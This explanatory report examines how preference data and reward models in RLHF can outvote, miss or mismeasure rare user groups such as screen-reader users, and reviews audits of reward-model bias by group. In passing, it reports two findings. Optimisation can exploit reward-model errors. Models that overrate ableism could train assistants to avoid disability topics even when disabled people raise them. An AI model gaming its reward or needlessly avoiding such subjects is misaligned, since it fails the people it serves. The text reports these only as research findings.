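# Representing rare user groups in preference data for reward models

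## How preference data becomes a reward model, and where a small group gets lost

Preference data come from raters, people who compare two or more AI answers to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer to predict what people would prefer. They then adjust the assistant until it produces answers that score highly. Projects that published a headcount in 2022 had between a few dozen and a few hundred raters, whose choices stood in for those of every later user.

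The preferences of a rare group, meaning one that makes up less than about 5% of the population or of users, can easily go unrepresented when developers turn raters' choices into a reward model's scores. For example, blind people may use a screen reader, which is software that reads the text on a screen aloud and lets them work by keyboard. An instruction to click the gear icon at the top right may be useless to them, even if it works well for everyone else. Whether that instruction gets a high score depends on who the raters were, what the developer asked them, and how the fitting procedure combined their choices.

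### From paired answers to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects preference data and fits a reward model to them, and then optimises the language model against the reward model. After a model's initial training on large bodies of text, developers now also use other methods, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers like mathematics. But they still use RLHF for style and for preferences that are hard to write down, including whether a table is better than a list of keystrokes.

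To create preference data, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares the textbook's title, gives an example from the public PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change. The rater preferred the second answer.

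Developers ask people to compare answers because they find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and Lambert points out that the model can still learn from the choice when both are wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Early work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to A or B before training.

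To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the data, the training program computes both scores, converts the gap between them into a probability of the rater's choice, and changes the model's parameters to increase that probability. Formally, it minimises the average negative log of that probability. Let P be the model's probability that a rater chooses A over B. When many raters judge the same pair, each vote for A raises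 the gap (A's score minus B's) in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to P. These effects cancel when P equals p, the share of raters who chose A, so a model flexible enough to fit the pair gives it a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the last step, the language model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the expected score minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Without the penalty, training can push the language model towards answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and applies the same Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself. An answer's score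 is then the scaled logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Because DPO uses the same formula, any effect the formula has on a small group also occurs in DPO.

Language models supply some of the labels. A developer can write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and have a language model judge or produce answers according to it. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how this AI feedback then enters training in much the same way as human choices. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

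### Ten raters in a thousand

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an assistant's users rely on screen readers and that a developer recruits raters in the same proportion. If 1,000 raters each make 50 comparisons, the ten who use screen readers contribute 500 of the 50,000 labels.

A prompt asks how to change the notification settings in an app. Answer A is a table of options with an instruction to click an icon. Answer B lists the keyboard steps in order. Among the other raters, 70% prefer A. Among members, 10% do. The pooled preference for A is

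0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.694

or 69.4%. With no members at all it would have been 70%. The fitted gap between the scores falls from 0.85 to 0.82. If members had been the only raters it would have been −2.20, a strong preference for B. The table gives the result for other mixtures.

| Members' share of the labels | Pooled preference for A | Fitted score gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 0.85 |
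| 1% | 69.4% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 67.0% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 64.0% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 40.0% | −0.41 |

For B to tie, members would have to supply a third of the labels, which means 333 raters instead of ten. Alternatively, the developer could count each label from the ten members about fifty times.

Optimisation can then nearly eliminate the answer a minority preferred. A reward gap of 0.82 between A and B still reflects the roughly three raters in ten who preferred B. But at the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the language model's odds of producing A over B are its starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ). With τ at 0.1 the multiplier is about 3,600, so a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end by giving B about once in 3,600 times. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the penalty coefficient τ can also be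 well below 0.1. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper on the method, used 0.001.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the general form of the problem, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The standard example is the rater's identity. They prove that with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. With two answers, this is majority rule. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.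 Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly.

Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. A million comparisons would still give 69.4%.

The developer may also never notice this failure. A reward model that puts A ahead correctly predicts 70% of the other raters' choices on this pair and 10% of members' choices, because those are the rates at which the two groups choose A. Overall it predicts 69.4%. A model that had each rater's membership as an input, and put the right answer first for both groups, would reach 70.2%, only 0.8 percentage points higher. The lower figure would look normal, since the formula that *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* fits to its helpfulness data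 gives about 72% for a reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. Because overall accuracy can hide the failure, developers have reason to audit reward models group by group.

A may still be the best answer if everyone must get the same one. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much the difference matters to them, so a sighted rater who finds the table a little neater counts for as much as a blind rater who cannot carry out the instruction at all. B would have the greater total benefit only if the average member of the small group lost more than 99 times what the average other user gained from A. That may well be true when one side loses the use of the app and the other gains a tidier layout, but the labels don't measure the size of either effect. Usually, though, the assistant doesn't have to give everyone A or B. It could give different people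 different answers, or give everyone a third answer that names the icon and also lists the keystrokes.

### When the prompt reveals the need

The majority's preference does not always override the group's, because the reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the input is the full conversation so far. If the user has written "I use a screen reader", their membership is no longer hidden context, and the reward model can learn to rank B first on prompts of that kind while still ranking A first elsewhere. The outcome then depends mostly on the group's share of the labels on those prompts and very little on its share of all labels.

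That share depends on whether the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. Suppose 100 of the 50,000 comparisons have prompts that mention a screen reader, and the 70% and 10% figures hold for them too. If a vendor assigns prompts to raters at random, about one of the 100 labels will come from a member, and A wins as before. If raters judge answers to their own prompts, perhaps 90 of the 100 labels will come from members. The pooled preference for A is then 16%, so B wins.

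Raters may judge replies to their own messages or to other people's. Anthropic's early raters wrote their own messages and chose between the replies. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had contractors judge answers to prompts that customers had submitted, so a sighted contractor would most likely have judged the answers to a blind customer's question.

The assumption that other raters still prefer A 70% of the time is probably too pessimistic, though. A sighted person who has just read the words "screen reader" may well pick the keyboard steps. If the 70% dropped to 40% on such prompts, B would win even without any labels from members. But sighted raters are less likely to know whether the listed keystrokes work in a particular screen reader, or which of two lists is less tiresome to hear read aloud. This also doesn't help members who ask their question without mentioning how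 they use a computer, because their prompts look like everyone else's and the 69.4% applies.

### Four failures

In the worked case, the small group was outvoted. The data recorded its preferences, but the fitting procedure averaged them with the majority's. Changing the weights or fitting more than one reward can fix this, but neither helps with the three other ways the group can get lost.

Missing coverage means that the group's members, situations or suitable answers never appear in the data. The example's thousand raters are a generous number. OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and if 40 raters are drawn at random, the chance that none uses a screen reader is 0.99^40, or 67%. Screening can then remove the few who do get in. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports choosing contractors partly by their agreement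 with the researchers' own labels on sensitive content, and Chalkidis adds that agreement on ranking answers counted too. On pairs like the one above, a researcher who prefers A would agree with a typical rater seven times in ten, but with a member of the group only once in ten. Coverage can also fail even if every member is included. If both candidate answers tell the user to click something, the member picks the less bad one, and weighting that choice more heavily doesn't help because the data contain no answer that works.

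A group can also get lost because there is too little data, when its preferences are on record but in numbers too small for a reliable estimate. Suppose the developer uses the members' 500 labels to learn a separate score for them. If one comparison in fifty concerns operating software, only ten labels bear on the question. If nine of the ten favour B, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 55% to almost 100%. That is just enough to conclude that members lean towards B, but far too imprecise for finer questions, such as whether they want the shortcut before or after the explanation. Unlike outvoting, this problem can be fixed with more labels, provided they come from members.

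Mismeasurement occurs when recorded choices do not reflect what members need, or do not come from members. A blind rater might judge the keyboard steps by how confident they sound, without trying them. The labelling page might work badly with a screen reader, making some choices close to random. People may also falsely claim membership to get paid work. If five of the ten recorded members did not use a screen reader and chose as other raters do, the group's recorded preference for A would be 40% instead of 10%. Collecting more labels from the same sources would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

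These failures can occur together, and fixing one may expose another. Counting each of a group's ten labels fifty times can keep the group from being outvoted, but the result then depends on ten noisy labels, some of which may be wrongly attributed to the group. Any technique that promises to represent a rare group should therefore be judged by which of the four failures it fixes.

### Who the raters are

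Lambert reports that professional workforces, mostly working through vendors, now produce the preference data for the most popular models. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Assistants also collect choices from their own users by showing two answers side by side or offering a thumbs-up button. Some products use these choices for training, while others use them only for evaluation.

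Developers used to disclose more about their raters than they do today. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families. For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave the number of contractors and their demographics. Of these contractors, 53% were based in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, and three-quarters were under 35. Chalkidis found nothing further on hiring or selection for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic described its 2022 raters, who were all in the United States and 68% white, but for Claude 3 and Claude 4 it says only that it works with several data-work platforms. Google mentions considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity, but not disability, for "certain" data projects, and it doesn't make clear whether those projects include preference data.

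*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. On the 12 questions about acquiring data, the average was 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. The index covers how data workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have, but none of the 12 questions concerns disability, age or any other personal characteristic, so even a full score would not show whether rare user groups are represented in preference data.

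Developers' reasons for choosing their raters are just as hard to find. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists decisions that every developer has to make, such as whether raters should be representative of the wider population and whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected responses. It finds that technical reports often justify these decisions only partially or not at all. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a kind of survey research and judge it by that field's standards. They find that RLHF falls short in defining the population and in aggregating the answers, the two steps where the ten raters in the example disappear.

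Some published tables of rater demographics include disability, but the examples are old. In *LaMDA* (2022), on a Google dialogue model, 12% of the volunteers who supplied conversations reported a disability from a list that runs from blindness to learning challenges. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, is more relevant here because its 324 workers made the pairwise choices that trained a preference model. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, one reported a vision difficulty, close to the 1% in the worked example. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the conversations. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not connect anyone's answers to their choices or tell whether that person was among the 50 or hardly took part.

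## Testing whether a reward model serves some groups worse, and what the tests have found

A reward model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a small group, so researchers test models group by group, in three ways. Some check how often the model's ranking matches the choices members of a group made. Others compare the model's scores for texts that differ only in their dialect or in the people they are about. Still others compare its scores for possible answers to survey questions with the answers a group gave pollsters.

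Only group members' own choices directly show whether the reward model predicts what they want. The other tests are cheaper because they need no new raters, but their results are harder to interpret.

### Agreement with a group's own choices

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran the most detailed test of this kind. For every pair of answers that a group's members judged, they recorded whether the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the member preferred. The group's agreement rate is

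agreement rate = pairs that the model and the member ranked the same way / all pairs that members judged

For an attribute such as religion, their measure of disparity is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's rate.

In the earlier screen-reader example, the model that puts the table of options first agrees with members 10% of the time and with everyone else 70% of the time, a disparity of 60 percentage points. The best possible model would put the keyboard steps first for members and the table first for everyone else. It would agree with members 90% of the time and with the others 70% of the time, which is still a disparity of 20 points, so zero is not always the right target. It is fairer to compare each group's rate with the best rate attainable for that group, which an auditor can estimate by having several of its members judge the same pairs.

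Li and colleagues took their human choices from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, Kirk's team used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. After completing a survey about themselves, 1,396 of them had conversations with AI models, usually six each: two on any subject, two about their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. Li and colleagues converted these ratings into pairs, so four rated answers gave six pairs.

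A big advantage of this design is that people judged answers to their own questions, but this also means the groups are compared on different questions. If one group asks more often about war or abortion, the reward model may agree with it less only because choices on those subjects are harder to predict. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so participants rarely had to choose between, say, a long table and a list of steps.

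The table gives results for nine publicly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences between groups at least as large as those observed if the model agreed equally with every group.

| Attribute | Smallest group compared | Disparity across the nine models (points) | p-value for the largest disparity | Models with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
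| Location | 43 people (Middle East) | 2.7 to 8.1 | 3.5 × 10^−20 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 8 (Indigenous) | 3.5 to 8.4 | 0.008 | 9 |
| Religion | 3 (Sikh) | 7.8 to 16.1 | 0.0002 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 (basic) | 4.2 to 11.1 | 0.000005 | 4 |
| Marital status | 21 (widowed) | 2.0 to 7.3 | 2 × 10^−8 | 7 |
| Education | 3 (some primary school) | 2.5 to 6.0 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Gender | 20 (non-binary) | 0.8 to 5.6 | 0.00004 | 4 |
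| Age | 95 (65 and over) | 1.0 to 5.4 | 4 × 10^−7 | 8 |
| Employment | 43 (unemployed, not seeking work) | 1.3 to 5.3 | 0.0007 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. They suggest that this is because the training data's labellers came from a few countries, but they have no data on who the labellers were. Better evidence comes from comparing RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b, which start from the same language model but use different preference data. Their location gaps are 8.1 and 5.1 points, and their religion gaps are 14.9 and 9.9. So the choice of preference data probably affects how unequal a reward model is, although other details of training may also differ. Li and colleagues also suggest that larger models tend to be fairer. I would not put much weight on that, since the largest model has the largest religion gap, 16.1 points.

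### Why tiny groups produce large gaps

One of the nine models, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, has a religion gap of 10.1 points, which is bigger than any location gap in the table. But its p-value is 0.22, meaning that differences this strong would turn up about one time in five even if religion made no difference to agreement.

Noise widens the gap between the highest and lowest group estimates because the gap depends only on the two extremes. An estimate based on a handful of people can easily be far above or below the true value. PRISM's ten religious groups include three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. The three Sikhs sent 52 messages, which yields roughly 117 pairs at PRISM's average of about 2.25 pairs per message.

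If a reward model agreed with every religious group exactly 65% of the time, the standard error would be 4.4 points for the Sikh participants and 0.3 points for the 711 non-religious participants. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points across all ten groups, and the smallest religion gap among the nine models is 7.8 points.

Even this is too optimistic, because it treats every pair as independent. Fifty comparisons by one person tell an auditor less than one comparison each by fifty people. If the model predicts someone's taste badly on one prompt, it will probably do so on the next one too. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. When each rater makes m comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same rater,

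design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of comparisons divided by the design effect. The ten screen-reader users in the earlier example made 50 comparisons each. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so their 500 comparisons give about as much information as 85 independent ones. If the model agrees with them 65% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. An audit of those ten people could therefore miss a gap as large as any of the location gaps in the table.

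| Correlation within a rater (ρ) | Effective comparisons from ten members | Margin of error (points) | Members needed for a margin of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.2 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 145 | 7.8 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 10.2 | 165 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 13.7 | 302 |

Asking the same ten people for more comparisons barely helps. With ρ at 0.1 and 500 comparisons each, their 5,000 labels would be worth about 98 independent ones, and the margin would only fall to 9.4 points. More comparisons could never raise the number of effective labels above 100, the number of members divided by ρ. Spreading the comparisons across more members is much more efficient. If each member made only ten, an audit would need about 266 members to reach the 2.5-point margin, but only 2,660 comparisons, compared with 8,250 from 165 members.

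The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption. It implies that members' individual agreement rates vary around 65% with a standard deviation of about 15 points, but the spread in a particular dataset may be larger or smaller. An auditor should calculate ρ from the data because so much depends on it.

Li and colleagues' significance test pools the comparisons within each group, and they describe no adjustment for clustering. PRISM's participants each supplied about 44 pairs. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be about 5.3, and chance alone would produce an average religion gap of about 16 points, as large as the largest religion gap Li and colleagues found.

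A rough correction is to divide the test statistic by the design effect. For RM-Mistral-7B, which has the lowest p-value of the nine models on all three of the main attributes, this raises the p-value for location from 3.5 × 10^−20 to about 0.008. The corrected p-values for ethnicity and religion are about 0.04 and 0.24. If ρ were 0.02, all three would stay below 0.001. The evidence for a difference by location is quite strong, but the strength of the evidence on religion depends on the correlation ρ, which Li and colleagues do not report. They could settle this by shuffling the group labels among participants thousands of times and counting how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

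### Scores for text about a group or in its dialect

Members of a small group are hard to recruit, so many researchers test reward models on altered texts instead. They change the dialect of a prompt or answer, or the person it mentions, and check whether the reward model's score changes. This isolates the effect of the alteration well, but it doesn't show which text members of the group would prefer to receive.

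In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They started from RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Removing the examples that involved programming left 1,843. A program then used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language. For example, it turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

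All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often on the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the PIN question, one model scored a refusal higher with the original wording but scored an answer revealing the PIN higher with the rewritten wording. This kind of failure matters because the user asks for the same thing but gets a worse answer only because of how they write.

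The accuracy figures assume that the better answer stays better after the rewriting. Mire and colleagues kept the labels from the original data and did not ask speakers of the dialect to choose between the answers. This hardly matters in the PIN example, since revealing the PIN is bad in any dialect, but speakers might well have chosen differently on questions of tone or style.

The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is weaker. When Mire and colleagues compared the mainstream version of each RewardBench answer with a machine rewrite in African American Language, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored the mainstream text higher, nine scored the African American Language text higher, and two showed no significant difference. This second test is imperfect too, because the texts were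 mostly tweets, which the researchers had to score without any prompt. Still, the machine rewriting probably explains part of the first result, since the models may have been giving lower scores to unnatural text rather than to the dialect. Student speakers of the dialect rated texts from one of the rewriting tools 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English to prompts in African American Language. Whether that harms speakers of the dialect depends on what they want, and a test cannot establish that without including their own choices. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

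Most of these models are from 2024 or earlier. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer text reward model from Skywork on pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. The model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

That finding alone would not prove that anyone gets worse answers, because a model could add one point to every answer's score whenever the prompt mentions a man and still rank the answers identically. But Demir and colleagues found that the increase was larger for answers that a language model had written in response to the white and male prompts. Mentioning race or gender therefore also changed the answers' scores relative to one another, which affects training. They report that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but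 widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

For disability, requiring equal scores would often be a mistake. If a prompt says that the user relies on a screen reader, the score for "click the gear icon" should fall. Demir and colleagues allow for this by labelling each of their roughly 2,500 pairs by whether the demographic detail matters to a correct answer. A test for disabled users would need similar labels, and people who use assistive technology would be the best judges of which details matter.

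Such score differences can change who appears in generated images once training or selection acts on them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with pictures of people of different races, paired them with neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the pictures to raise their reward scores. With the reward model ImageReward, 76.1% of the pictures of non-White people became pictures of White people, and with another, HPS, 89.2% did. The researchers identified race with CLIP, an image model that was also one of the models under test, so the exact percentages may be off, but the shift is too large to dismiss for that reason.

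Researchers sometimes have an AI model write the group's text as well. Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the replies. Non-religious replies averaged −6.33, and Buddhist ones averaged −7.23. Their correction method, FaRM, is designed to even out such scores. These scores measure how a reward model rates an AI model's impression of each group, and real members of the group might disagree with both the impression and the score.

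### Similarity to a group's survey opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with opinion polls. The main source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and the replies of 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle had each reward model score every possible reply and converted the scores into percentages. Elle then measured alignment by comparing those percentages with each group's replies.

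Suppose a question has four ordered options, the model's percentages are 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group's are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Turning the model's percentages into the group's means moving replies an average of one step along the scale. The largest possible average is three steps, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Identical percentages would give an alignment of 1.

Overall alignment depended mainly on which reward model Elle tested, but the order of the groups, from most to least aligned, was fairly similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.3 among ethnic groups. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

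Part of this consistency could come from the measure itself. If a reward model's scores hardly distinguish between the options, its percentages will be nearly equal, and so closest to those of the groups whose answers are most evenly split. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order without favouring anyone's opinions. The groups with more extreme political views ranked near the bottom, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out a real bias against them.

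A more basic limit is that OpinionQA measures opinions on politics and social questions. These may matter when someone asks an assistant about those subjects, but they are very weak evidence of whether a person can follow its instructions for changing a phone's settings. OpinionQA doesn't divide people by disability, and even if it did, a model's close agreement with disabled people's political views would not show that the model gives them usable answers.

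Elle also prompted the reward models to adopt a particular group's view. One prompt described a person, another asked for a reply as a member of the group, and a third included a survey question that established membership. The differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the group's opinions better without the prompt.

Mentioning a screen reader in the prompt likewise helps only if the reward model has learned what that implies for the answer. Elle's results suggest that naming a group does not reliably give the model that knowledge. However, those results concern opinions, and a statement such as "I can't use a mouse" has much clearer implications for the answer. Elle ran the models between March and November 2024, so newer models may respond better.

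### What these tests cover on disability

None of these studies measures how often a reward model agrees with disabled raters. The demographic questions that Kirk and colleagues list for PRISM cover age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence, but not disability. Li and colleagues therefore could not include disability among the nine attributes they compared.

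The only direct result on disability concerns stereotypes. Elle tested reward models on BBQ, a set of 31,372 multiple-choice items in which one reply relies on a stereotype about a group. Some items don't give enough information to answer, so the right reply is that nobody can tell. Elle reports that all the reward models did worse on items about disabled people than on items about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people.

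The detailed figures give this only weak support. Elle published a breakdown by group for one model, Beaver, after removing the "unknown" replies. Beaver chose correctly on 45.0% of items about blind people, 43.2% about autistic people, 62.5% about people with cerebral palsy, and 45.2% about Hispanic people. With two replies left, guessing would give 50%, so the model was bad at the task for most groups and not clearly worse for disabled people. BBQ also tests what a model assumes about disabled people, not whether its answers are useful to them, so it would not detect an answer that tells a blind user to click an icon they cannot see.

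Disabled people's own ratings of AI output are closer to what an audit requires, but an auditor must also compare such ratings with a reward model's scores. An auditor could do this without retraining any model by asking group members to judge pairs of answers that the developer had kept out of the training data. They should also say whether either answer is usable, because the model's ranking can match theirs perfectly even when both answers are useless.

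Adding a question about disability to a general survey would not be enough, because the survey would include too few screen-reader users. If 1% of PRISM's 1,396 active participants used screen readers, there would be about 14 of them, and with ρ at 0.1 the margin of error would be about 9 points. An auditor would need about 84 group members making 50 comparisons each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shortfall of 5 points, assuming a far larger comparison group. Narrowing the margin of error to 2.5 points would take about 165 members. At the same 1% share, a general sample would need 16,500 raters to include 165 screen-reader users, nearly twelve times the number of active participants in PRISM.

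## How disabled people's needs and judgments differ from what models learn

Disabled people can judge an AI answer differently from a reward model. The model may score a sentence highly as a compliment when they find it demeaning. They may want short numbered steps when the model scores a table higher. The model may also give a high score to an answer that is wrong for them, such as one with a keyboard shortcut that their screen reader doesn't have.

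Judgment and form are matters of preference. If blind users prefer a list to a paragraph, the list is better for them. But whether a keyboard shortcut works is a matter of fact, and a rater who picks the answer with the wrong shortcut has made a mistake. More opinions won't correct that mistake, so someone has to try the shortcut.

How much an error matters, though, is a preference. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) reviews 76 papers on how algorithms harm disabled people. It cites a finding that punctuation errors in video captions hinder deaf viewers more than spelling mistakes do. The usual measure of caption accuracy, the share of wrong words, doesn't reflect this difference.

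Nearly all the evidence on these differences comes from tests of language models or filters for abusive text. The BBQ results on stereotypes came from reward models, but they were weak. A language model's answers also depend on its pretraining text, so a bad answer doesn't prove that a reward model scored it highly. Applying the other findings to reward models is therefore an inference. It is most plausible when a study compares disabled people with non-disabled people, who probably supply most preference labels. It is also fairly plausible when a study has a language model rate text, because developers use language models to produce preference labels in much the same way.

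### What counts as demeaning

Gadiraju, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn't say offensive but*, held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and annotated its replies. Participants objected to subtle stereotypes they knew from films and their own lives, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or the non-disabled person who comes to the rescue, but they rarely called a reply offensive or toxic. Wang and colleagues reproduce one exchange from the study in which the chatbot wrote about a man whose friends tell him he can't play basketball because he is in a wheelchair. A rater unfamiliar with these stereotypes could easily pick the more inspiring of two stories without noticing anything wrong.

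Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) measured such differences in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They collected 175 ableist comments (comments expressing prejudice against disabled people) and 25 others for comparison. 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a scale from 1 to 10. Four language models rated all 200.

| Who rated | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of the other comments |
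|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did on both scales. The gap may be smaller for ordinary text, because Phutane and colleagues took many of the comments from posts in which disabled people had complained about them.

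The models gave comments different toxicity ratings than disabled people did, and also ranked them in a different order. The difference in order matters for a reward model, which would not be affected by a uniform gap in ratings because the order would stay the same. The largest differences were on comments that sound kind. For example, disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.7 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8.

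Across the ableist comments, the rank correlation between a model's toxicity ratings and disabled people's ranged from 0.36 for GPT-4 to 0.51 for Gemini. If the ratings followed a bell curve, these correlations would mean that a model put a random pair of comments in the same order as disabled people 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each comment had only six or seven ratings from disabled people.

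Making a model more sensitive to ableism would not necessarily fix this. One comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.3 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. If a model that overrates ableism in this way labelled preference data, its labels could train an assistant to avoid the subject even when disabled people raise it.

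Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations of why a comment was ableist. Many found the explanations generic, clinical or condescending, and some asked for more warmth. The models were from 2024, and a later study with GPT-4o had a more favourable result.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark up short stories about someone with their own disability. Participants picked out ableist phrases, explained the problem and rewrote the sentence. The researchers combined these notes into one human version per story and had GPT-4o produce an AI version. Just over 100 other disabled people then compared the two, believing that both came from an AI.

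They agreed with the points in each version equally often, about 72% of the time. Yet 44% preferred the AI version overall, 23% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. They liked the AI version's plain language and the way its corrections matched its explanations. They found the human version richer and closer to lived experience, but also wordy and inconsistent. Those complaints may have little to do with how disabled people write, because the human version combined several people's notes, which GPT-4o had summarised and the researchers had edited.

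The overall choice in this study is the same kind of label used to train reward models. Among people with a preference, 65% chose the AI version, so a reward model trained on their choices would score it higher. The labels would not show that people chose it for its clarity and consistency, and agreed with its judgments no more often than with the other version's. A developer could easily mistake the labels for evidence that disabled people prefer the AI's view of what is demeaning.

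Some participants thought the AI's corrections removed too much. One objected that it had cut the mention of a character's deafness, and another said that softening the language around mental illness played down what people go through. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models portray disability, similarly warns that the models often replace pain and depression with positive language. Raters who want to be kind could reinforce this tendency, since the more cheerful of two answers may look more respectful.

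### Length, structure and directness

Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who use both AI tools and accessibility forums to solve computer problems. Ten of the 14 wanted structured, step-by-step answers. A screen reader reads text in sequence, so its users can't skim an answer and may have to replay a long paragraph several times to find one instruction. Lists and headings help because screen readers have keys for jumping between them. Five participants said that AI tools had written paragraphs even after they asked for steps.

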